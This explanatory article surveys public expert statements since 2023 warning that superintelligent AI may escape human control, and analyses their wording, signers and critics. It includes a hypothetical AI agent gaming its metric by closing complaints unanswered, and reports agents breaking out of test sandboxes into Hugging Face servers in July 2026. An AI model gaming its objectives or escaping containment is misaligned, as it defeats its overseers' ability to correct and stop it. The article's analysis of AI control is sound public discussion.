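# Signed expert statements on the unsolved control of superintelligent AI

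## What the statements are and what a signature can mean

Since 2023 AI scientists, and some of the executives whose companies build the most capable AI systems, have put their names to a series of short public texts warning that advanced AI could escape human control. Some of the texts run to a single sentence and others to a page or more. None has legal force, so their weight comes from who signed. The worry is much older than the texts. The British mathematician I.J. Good, whom CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites as a forerunner, wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The main texts, with a few close relatives, came out in this order:

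- 22 March 2023: signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to halt their largest training runs for six months.
- 30 May 2023: signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a danger.
- October 2023: Western and Chinese scientists held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes.
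- 2024: a second dialogue, in Beijing, proposed red lines (things no AI system should be allowed to do), according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.
- June 2024: thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to confidentiality agreements that they said silenced them, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported.
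- 8 September 2024: a third dialogue, in Venice, produced the text catalogued in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).
- July 2025: a fourth dialogue, in Shanghai, dealt with AI systems that deceive people; a fifth statement followed in 2026.
- 22 October 2025: signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition.
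- March 2026: unions, religious bodies and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping people in charge of AI.
- 28 July 2026: 1,134 employees of AI companies asked Washington for help in building the means to slow AI down, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported.
- 28 September 2026: Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, in the form of a co-written paper with no open list of signers.
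- October 2026: 463 experts from 34 countries asked developers to cut AI models capable of hacking off from the internet by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about how far off it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put it one to ten years away, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. The definition covers only performance. A system could meet it whatever its goals were and whether or not anyone could switch it off, so those two properties need separate terms.

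Alignment is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Control is people's ability to oversee, correct and stop an AI system, whatever its goals. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to work on its backlog of customer complaints and scores it by how few remain open. The agent finds that closing a complaint unanswered lowers the count as much as resolving it, and starts closing hundreds of them. It is misaligned, because its managers wanted satisfied customers, but the company still has control. Each closure needs a clerk's approval, and when the clerk notices the pattern and reopens the complaints, an engineer shuts the agent down. Conversely, an agent could do exactly what its managers want while having such wide access to the company's machines that nobody could stop it if they changed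 their minds.

Control of this kind is a backstop for when alignment fails, and it worked here because the clerk could tell a resolved complaint from an abandoned one. A superintelligent system would by definition be better than the clerk at nearly everything, presumably including making an abandoned complaint look resolved. That is the main reason to treat its control as a separate problem from the control of today's software. It doesn't prove the problem insoluble, because some safeguards depend very little on outwitting the machine. One is air gapping, the physical or logical isolation of a computer from outside networks, which the October 2026 signers asked for as a default. They had in mind a failure in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that makes machine-learning tools. That was a breakdown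 of containment, but it would be a loss of control in the strict sense only if people had become unable to stop the agents.

Even if both problems were solved, an AI aligned to its developer's goals could still do harm if those goals were bad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in September 2026 that companies "can't even align or control their AIs today", and added that success would give a tiny group of people an obedient army of superintelligences. Someone might sign one of these texts because of that concern alone.

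### Assent, demand and promise

What has a person done by signing? It depends on the grammar of the text, and three invented one-line statements show how.

Signing the statement "No one yet knows how to keep an AI system smarter than its makers under human control" means agreeing with a factual claim. The signature is some evidence for the claim if the signer is in a position to know. The claim could turn out to be false, but signing it doesn't commit the signer to do anything.

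A statement such as "Governments should forbid companies to train AI systems above a fixed size" is a demand on others. People can support it for quite different reasons, such as fear of extinction, of unemployment, or of a few firms growing too powerful. A long list of signatures therefore shows agreement on the policy but is much weaker evidence of agreement on the facts. Governments decide whether to act on the demand.

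A statement such as "We will train no system more capable than our present one until outside inspectors have approved it" is a promise about the signers' own conduct. Only people with authority over a training run can make such a promise, and they can be caught breaking it.

"AI companies should stop training larger systems" is plainly a demand when a professor signs it. If the head of an AI company signs it and goes on training, he has broken no promise, although his signature can look like one. He may consistently say that he would stop if everyone did. Readers who take his signature for a pledge will later accuse him of bad faith, when the fairer complaint may be that he never made a pledge.

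Long statements usually combine several claims with several demands. A signature formally covers all of them, but the signer may have cared about only one.

### Whether the text mentions control at all

Not every warning about AI is about control. Drafters can state outright that control is unsolved, as in "Nobody could reliably stop a superintelligent system today." They can also imply it, as in "Nobody should build a superintelligent system until its makers have shown that they could stop it." That condition would have little point if everyone thought the makers had already met it. But the implication is weaker than the statement, because someone who believes the makers could stop their system and only wants to see proof could honestly sign the second sentence but not the first.

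A statement can also leave out control entirely, as in "AI could kill as many people as a pandemic." A signer might be picturing a machine that resists being switched off, or a terrorist using a perfectly obedient machine to plan an attack with a pathogen, which would involve no failure of control. A signature on such a statement is therefore not, by itself, evidence of what the signer thinks about control, even if many signers have spoken about it elsewhere. None of these wordings settles whether the control problem can be solved, since a problem that is unsolved now could be solved next year.

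### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published its pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The letter is dated 22 March, but press coverage began on 29 March. Bengio signed that day, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

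"Pause Giant AI Experiments" said that companies were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It argued that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that they should be more confident when the possible effects are larger. It said companies were not planning with anything like that care. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

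They therefore asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. Work on existing systems could continue.

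So the letter makes a demand of others, based on its claim that control is unsolved, and contains no promise by anyone. But it uses "control" loosely. It calls the race between companies "out-of-control", describes the systems as beyond reliable control, and asks readers whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization" in a passage that also covers propaganda and the automation of jobs. Only the remark about the systems uses the word in the sense defined above.

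More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other signers were Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI. The count later reached 31,810, but it is a poor measure of expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the launch, says that the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations, and that the other signers first heard of it when asked to sign. The letter had leaked early and pranksters had added false names. The institute then vouched for the names at the top of the list, and conceded that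 not all signers agreed with it "a hundred percent".

Some critics thought the letter overstated what AI could do. The linguist Emily Bender called it "dripping with AI hype", TRT World reported. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and two others as evidence of AI's "profound risks". Gebru objected that science-fiction scenarios were crowding out the harms AI was already doing. The institute answered that concern for present and future harms can go together, and the letter's requests on liability and auditing do apply to present harms. But Gebru had a point about the main request, because the pause would not have affected systems already on the market, as the institute stressed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought the letter asked for too little. He thought alignment might take decades and wanted a pause with no end date.

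Others doubted that the request could work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates declined to sign because he did not think that asking one group to stop would solve the problem. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", but did not set a number. It replied to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It also admitted that the governance it wanted would take longer than six months, so the pause looks more like a way to gather political will than time to finish the work.

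The institute's most interesting argument was that the companies would themselves like a pause but kept going for fear of one another, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. If that is right, a joint promise from the very few firms able to train at that scale mattered most, and a petition signed mostly by other people could not supply it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported the launch.

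No pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was correcting an earlier draft of the letter and describing the company's schedule. The institute said that UNESCO had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics. A year after the letter, the institute acknowledged that instead of pausing, the companies had made vast investments in infrastructure for training still larger systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

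## The one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed this task "alongside" work on other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. The chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed it after refusing to sign the pause letter.

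### The wording

To mitigate a risk is to make it smaller or less harmful, which both someone who wants to outlaw advanced AI and someone who would settle for slightly better testing can agree to. Using the word also assumes that there is a risk, but the drafters didn't argue for this or estimate how large the risk is. One signer might put the chance of extinction at one in ten, while another might put it at one in a million and think that even so small a chance of losing everybody deserves a worldwide effort.

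"Extinction" is the strongest word in the sentence, but it is also narrow. Presumably it means the death of every human being, so it would not cover a future in which people live on but can no longer correct or stop the machines, although that would be loss of control in the full sense. "From AI" is broad, covering misuse of an obedient machine as well as a failure of control. The drafters also did not specify which AI they meant. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems", but the sentence has no such limit, and at least one signer was more worried about the systems of 2023.

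The demand for "a global priority" leaves room for other priorities. It is not addressed to anyone in particular, since "global" includes every government without assigning a task to any of them.

The word "alongside" has caused the most trouble because it can be read in two ways. It could mean that the world should work on the danger from AI as it works on pandemics and nuclear war, or that AI is as dangerous as they are. The grammar favours the first reading, but the Center headed its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which favours the second. Even on the first reading, how much a signer is asking for depends on how much he thinks the world does about pandemics and nuclear war. If he thinks governments neglect both, he is not asking for much. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement, called it "a really low bar" in *On the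 Catastrophic Risk of AI*.

The comparison is also odd because a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people without killing everyone. A reader who sees extinction listed beside them may therefore take AI more seriously or take the word "extinction" less literally. Some signers read the statement the first way and others the second.

The statement omits the cause of the extinction, how likely it is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. The Center listed eight broad categories of risk elsewhere on its website, including the "weaponisation" of AI and its use to manipulate the news, but signatories endorsed only the sentence. An article in Stuff (2023) complained that none of these scenarios was a specific pathway to extinction, which left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it.

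The statement also does not mention control, which is easy to overlook because so many readers read the subject into it. The Decoder quoted Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of the think tank KIRA, who listed the "unresolved controllability of current and future systems" among the reasons to worry about AI and added that the open letter underlined this. It did not, and someone who feared only misuse could have signed it.

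### Why it was only one sentence

The Center for AI Safety published the sentence with a short preamble, which it has kept on its *Statement on AI Risk* web page. The Center wrote that people were already discussing a wide range of AI risks, but that it could be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. It wanted to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", and to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who took severe risks seriously.

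In the technical sense, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose a hundred researchers each worry privately about extinction, but each believes the other ninety-nine would laugh at the worry. They all keep quiet, which reinforces their mistaken beliefs about each other. A survey that told each researcher in confidence what the others thought would help a little, but a public list helps much more, because everyone on it can see the other names and knows that the others have seen them too.

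David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

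When a statement is meant to show how many people are worried, the signatures matter more than the wording, and each added clause is likely to put off some signers. Hendrycks told the newspaper that the Center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He said it had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a menu "dilutes the message".

The pause letter had just shown that proposing a remedy could lose a statement support. It lacked the most powerful people in the AI companies, as Time noted, and many critics thought its proposed solution implausible. Hassabis was one of those critics. He explained his refusal to sign to a book's author, in a chapter that the LessWrong user williamkiely copied out in *williamkiely's Shortform*. He argued that a moratorium would bind only the people who signed it, and that nobody would be able to monitor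 the rest of the world. Chips would also keep improving, so after a long enough pause a lone programmer might have the computing power that now takes a data center. The race would then involve many more people, most of them strangers to one another. Whether or not he was right, his argument was against a remedy, so it does not apply to a statement that proposes none.

Hassabis said that he "thought long and hard" before signing the shorter text, and that he would have liked one more sentence about the benefits of AI. If the Center had added one, other signers might have asked for sentences on bias or autonomous weapons, and the Center might have ended up with the long letter it was trying to avoid.

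Accounts of who started the statement differ slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* credits the Center with writing it, while Krueger told the Canadian committee that he "initiated" it. Both could be true if he suggested a joint statement and the Center wrote it. Roose reported that the drafters first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the big AI labs, where some employees signed. This order was sensible because signing after Hinton takes less courage than signing first.

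### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed at launch, by Roose's count, and a day later TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) gave the number as more than 370. Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from later that year, gives the highest published figure, "more than 500". The Center's own page lists names but no total. The pause letter had far more signatures, 31,810, but the Center verified each signer by email or personal contact, which should have kept out the kind of prank signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in March.

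The signers came from several quite different groups:

- Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, stand at the top of the list. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared it with them, did not sign. Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis, who had won the award in earlier years, did.
- Authors of the field's standard textbooks signed: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig on AI in general, Bengio and Ian Goodfellow on deep learning, and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.
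- Altman, Hassabis and Amodei brought many senior colleagues with them, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei.
- Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz signed, as did James Manyika and Marian Croak of Google. No leader of Meta did. Time reported that Meta's employees were absent altogether, but a 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list has one Meta research scientist, Felix Juefei Xu.
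- TechNode counted three Chinese signers at the start: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center's list also has Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and researchers at the companies SenseTime and ByteDance.
- Experts on the two dangers in the comparison signed too, such as Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases at Stanford, and Allison Macfarlane, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. So did the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, the congressman Ted Lieu, the musician Grimes, and Bill Gates, who had turned down the pause letter.

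The Center sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A little over half of the first fifty names are in the first category. The sorting is a little arbitrary, as Amodei counts as a scientist and Altman as a notable figure, but it shows that much of the list was never meant as technical testimony about AI. A climate scientist's signature is evidence that the worry has spread beyond computer science, but it is little evidence about whether engineers can control an AI system.

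### What signatories said they meant

Krueger ties the statement to control more plainly than any other signer whose account appears here. Companies are trying to build superintelligent AI, he told the Canadian committee, "but we don't know how to control superintelligent AI". He said that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and that after a decade and thousands of papers researchers still do not understand how existing systems work. Safety tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Companies therefore try to give their systems the right goals, but they can do so only approximately, and Krueger thinks that even a small error could lead a superintelligence to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own purposes.

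His testimony gives the full argument from unsolved alignment and control to extinction, and the sentence he initiated contains none of its steps. He testified well after 2023, but the testimony is probably a fair guide to what he meant at the time, since he told the committee that he already feared extinction by superintelligent AI when he began studying under Bengio. He has also used stronger wording since 2023. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, January 2026) puts the danger above other priorities, while the 2023 sentence puts it "alongside" them.

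Within a week of signing, Yi Zeng explained his reasons in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023). He wrote that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war because all three are hard to predict, affect everyone and can kill on a vast scale. He described two separate routes to extinction. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants, and compete with them for resources. He thought the short-term route was more urgent. Present AI processes information without understanding it, he argued, so it could carry out an operation that threatens human survival without grasping what death is, and people might not notice in time. It could also inflame hostility between groups, steer autonomous weapons, or be used by people who mean harm.

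The unnoticed error in Zeng's account is a failure of control that requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile goal, only that people fail to oversee the machine. His other short-term cases are mostly misuse. On the long-term danger, he later made a point about alignment, telling the UN Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records.

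Zeng also specified what should be done and by whom, which the drafters had left out. He wanted developers to act first and every country to join a global safety committee. He had also signed the pause letter, and he insisted that neither text was meant to impede AI development. That understates the pause letter, which asked companies to stop their largest training runs for six months.

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, said he signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea "that there's no risk at all". He said he knew neither the probability nor the timescale, only that the probability was above zero. Controlling AI systems might turn out to be "way easier" than expected, he said, but nobody yet knew how to build them safely, and even if one company found out, others could build them badly or misuse open models. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer when she signed,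 gave a similar answer three years later. She told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything beyond that "is just me guessing". She still thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss the danger.

Other signers have offered guesses. Royle cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Amodei has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which sounds like a broader category than extinction. The 22-word statement is compatible with all of these views.

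Hendrycks, who organised and signed the statement, sent CBS a list of "numerous pathways", Dan Bova reported in Entrepreneur. It begins with AI-designed bioweapons and global misinformation, both of which people could cause using AI systems that follow instructions. He added that people may come to depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down is no longer simple. In this case too, people would lose control without the AI rebelling, because they would rely on it too much to use a working off switch.

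Schneier regretted his signature two days after the launch. He does not believe that AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket" as risks worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and the headlines surprised him. When he signed, he was thinking of human power outgrowing human government, with hackers and badly set incentives causing catastrophic damage. He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparison, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

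The sentence invites this mistake because it sets extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war, which most people don't think of as extinction risks, though Schneier more or less blames careless reading. His case also shows a weakness in the plan to create common knowledge. His name is still on the 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, so anyone who counted the names to learn how many experts feared extinction would have included a man who had publicly said he did not. We can't know how many others signed with similar views and never wrote about it.

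### What a signature committed anyone to

None of the signers promised to do anything, and even the heads of AI companies did not agree to slow down, admit inspectors, or spend a set share of their budgets on safety. Hendrycks wanted the world to put as much effort into AI as it had put into reducing the danger of nuclear war, but he said so in the press release, not in the statement.

Roose reported that a week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had suggested that the leading companies cooperate, do more technical research and help to create an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Altman also favoured government licences for the makers of the most powerful models. These specific proposals can be criticised in ways that the 22-word statement cannot, but they were OpenAI's own, and signing the statement did not mean endorsing them.

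Signing the statement committed people to an opinion, at least in public. A chief executive who had signed could hardly dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction a year later without someone pointing to the signature. Hassabis valued the statement for that reason. He said that if anyone cited LeCun to show that there was nothing to debate, the reply would be that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and he himself disagreed. The statement worked by that modest standard. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

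The statement addresses whether AI could cause extinction and whether the world should care, but not whether its signers think AI can be controlled. Altman signed it in May, and he could have done so while believing that OpenAI already knew how to control a superintelligent system. In July, the company admitted that it did not.

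## Who did not sign in 2023 and the reasons they gave

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had not signed, though his fellow Turing laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were at the top of the list. The Center for AI Safety's press release listed the companies whose executives had signed and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". The 2024 copy of the list has two Meta employees, the research scientist Felix Juefei Xu and Angie French, a director of marketing science whom the Center had filed under "AI Scientists".

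Mobile World Live linked Meta's absence to the company's recent suggestions, mostly from LeCun, that people were exaggerating the dangers of AI.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun dismissed the warnings from the start, tweeting that the most common reaction among AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He called it "complete B.S." in a later interview, while he was still at Meta.

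According to TechCrunch's summary, LeCun argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack abilities that a cat has: persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. In his view, they show only that "you can manipulate language and not be smart". He thought they would never lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He did not deny that such AI could exist one day, but said it would need new methods, and pointed to his own team's work on systems that learn from video of the real world.

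LeCun's reasoning seems to be that a machine would have to plan and understand the world to take control from people, and that today's machines can't do this and larger versions of them won't either. On this view, nobody has a design for the dangerous machine yet, so it is too early to panic about controlling it. In a public debate against Bengio, LeCun said what would happen once somebody did have a design: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it."

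The claim about today's machines was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. AI agents have since learned to carry out long software tasks, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 did not need to understand the physical world. LeCun could still be right that language models will never match people at everything, but a system may be hard to control long before it reaches that point.

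The last step, "We won't build it", is weaker because it depends on safety tests reliably revealing the danger beforehand, which David Krueger doubts, and on every company then holding back despite its competitors, which the organisers of the pause letter doubted. If either doubt is correct, good intentions at Meta would not be enough.

LeCun also misjudged his fellow laureates. Some weeks before the statement came out, he wrote in a Facebook exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither "Yoshua nor Geoff" believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Bengio, Hinton and Aaronson all signed, and Hinton's estimate of the chance is far from negligible. The Center hoped a public list would correct this sort of mistake, but the list doesn't seem to have changed LeCun's opinion of the risk.

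By May 2026 he had left Meta and founded his own company, AMI Labs. He was now mainly criticising Dario Amodei's forecasts of mass white-collar job losses, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). He told Axios, in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", and he advised people to listen to economists instead. He also said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction, and he called the warnings "extremely destructive".

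That is a real drawback and a reason to word warnings carefully, but it has no bearing on whether they are true. LeCun's advice about chief executives is sensible, but it does not apply to Hinton or Bengio, who do not run AI companies. LeCun himself now has a company's prospects to think about.

### Whether extinction is the urgent problem

Other critics accepted that AI might escape control but did not consider preventing extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) was a reply published on the day the statement appeared. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, and Arvind Narayanan studies the effects of AI on society. They accepted that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would "go rogue" and wipe out humanity.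 But they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they thought other dangers from AI were as important and much more urgent.

The three critics argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them ought to be closing their data centres and letting national governments take over. The researchers ought to be calling for the systems to be abolished, not working on their safety. If the signers instead believed, as the critics suspected, that runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, then the critics thought governments should start with the harms AI was already doing, such as worsening inequality and giving "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" a tool against people's freedom.

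The dilemma leaves out a third position, which many signers probably held. If the danger is ten years away and preparing for it will also take ten years, the work is urgent now. The critics' argument also relied heavily on their guess that a further scientific advance was needed, which looks less likely to be right after three more years of rapid progress.

The three critics had a better argument about misuse. They wrote that a "rogue human" with an AI's help could do anything a rogue AI could, and much sooner. That is a good reason to worry about people first, but weak grounds for rejecting the statement, because its wording also covers misuse. The critics took "risks from AI" to imply an autonomous machine, so they were partly objecting to their own reading of the statement.

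Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He recognised the risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought the benefits to medicine, road safety and education far outweighed them. He also repeated the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that people have panicked over most new technologies, including cars, elevators (said to cause brain fever) and recorded sound (said to harm babies).

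History gives some reason to doubt such warnings. But as far as anyone knows, the inventors of the elevator were not the ones warning about brain fever, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology they fear. Ng conceded that the new fears had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He said he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind and would talk to people who might explain the danger to him. It was reasonable to ask, because the Center for AI Safety had deliberately left out of its one-sentence statement any explanation of how AI would cause extinction.

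Ng also argued that regulators have limited time, and that working to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered letting it do, would leave them less time for privacy, transparency and competition law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, dismissed much of the alarm. "A lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis," she told ABC News, as the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) records. Some of the dissent came from Bengio's own institute, Mila. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, co-written by two of Mila's core members, Lajoie and Sridhar, argues against making a rogue superintelligence the focus of attention.

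Dan Hendrycks, who organised the statement, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" The choice can still matter, because a legislature may well pass only one AI law in a session. But some measures address both kinds of risk. Outside audits of AI systems could uncover discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and Lazar and his colleagues themselves wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and prepare for new ones. The two sides disagree mostly about which danger should shape those institutions.

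Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* made the same objection in 2025. It accepted that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but put present harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. It also mentioned evidence that progress had slowed, which has not held up.

### The ideology behind the warning

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had criticised the pause letter, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why people with so much power over AI were worried about extinction in particular. They attributed the worry to a set of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ a good deal, but Gebru and Torres see in all of them the hope that technology will bring humanity, or something descended from it, a much larger and better future. Longtermists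 think the loss of that future would be most of the harm of extinction, because far more people might live in it than are alive today. Torres argued in Salon, two weeks after the statement, that the "tech-bros" were therefore not chiefly worried about "you and me".

The list of signers partly supports these critics. It includes William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves, three Oxford philosophers closely associated with longtermism, and several staff of Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the technological singularity, also signed. But the same copy of the list includes the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and an official of the World Council of Churches, who are unlikely to have signed out of commitment to a posthuman future.

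Even for the longtermists, the argument is better as an explanation of why they care about extinction than as evidence that they are wrong about the risk. Someone who values the distant future too highly may overestimate how bad extinction would be, but has no obvious reason to overestimate how likely it is, except that people tend to see dangers to whatever they care about. Gebru separately objected that the warning put so much emphasis on what machines might do of their own accord, when it came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". She thought the attention belonged on the companies.

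### The charge of hype and self-interest

The most common complaint was the one Gebru made about money. Some critics thought the executives had signed for publicity. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had written in March that for a man in Sam Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is very capable, and investors may pay more attention to the capability than to the danger.

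Others suspected a plan to shape the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who found the Center's funding opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding. Social media companies such as Facebook had already tried asking for rules and then helping officials write them. Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A licence to train large models costs OpenAI and a start-up roughly the same in lawyers and inspections, but only OpenAI can easily afford it. Lazar and his colleagues thought the signers' proposals would "further cement their power", and warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted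 as the firefighters".

The best evidence for the charge is Altman's behaviour that spring. He favoured licences for the makers of the most powerful models, but when the European Union proposed its own rules he threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe, then partly withdrew the threat, as DW reported. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'* took him to oppose any rules that he and his peers had not helped to write. That suspicion is fair, but he could also have sincerely wanted licences for dangerous future systems and thought that the European rules for present ones were badly drafted. Whatever he wanted, the sentence he signed proposes no rules, so it could have helped him only by influencing public opinion.

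Defenders of the statement reply that many signers had no commercial interest in AI. Hinton had already left Google, Andrew Barto and Martin Hellman were retired professors, and the list includes many philosophers, physicists and doctors. This is a good answer to the accusation that the whole list was an advertisement, but dozens of signers worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and many of those with no commercial interest also had no special knowledge of AI. The strongest support for the reply comes from signers who had that knowledge and no commercial interest, such as Barto and Bengio.

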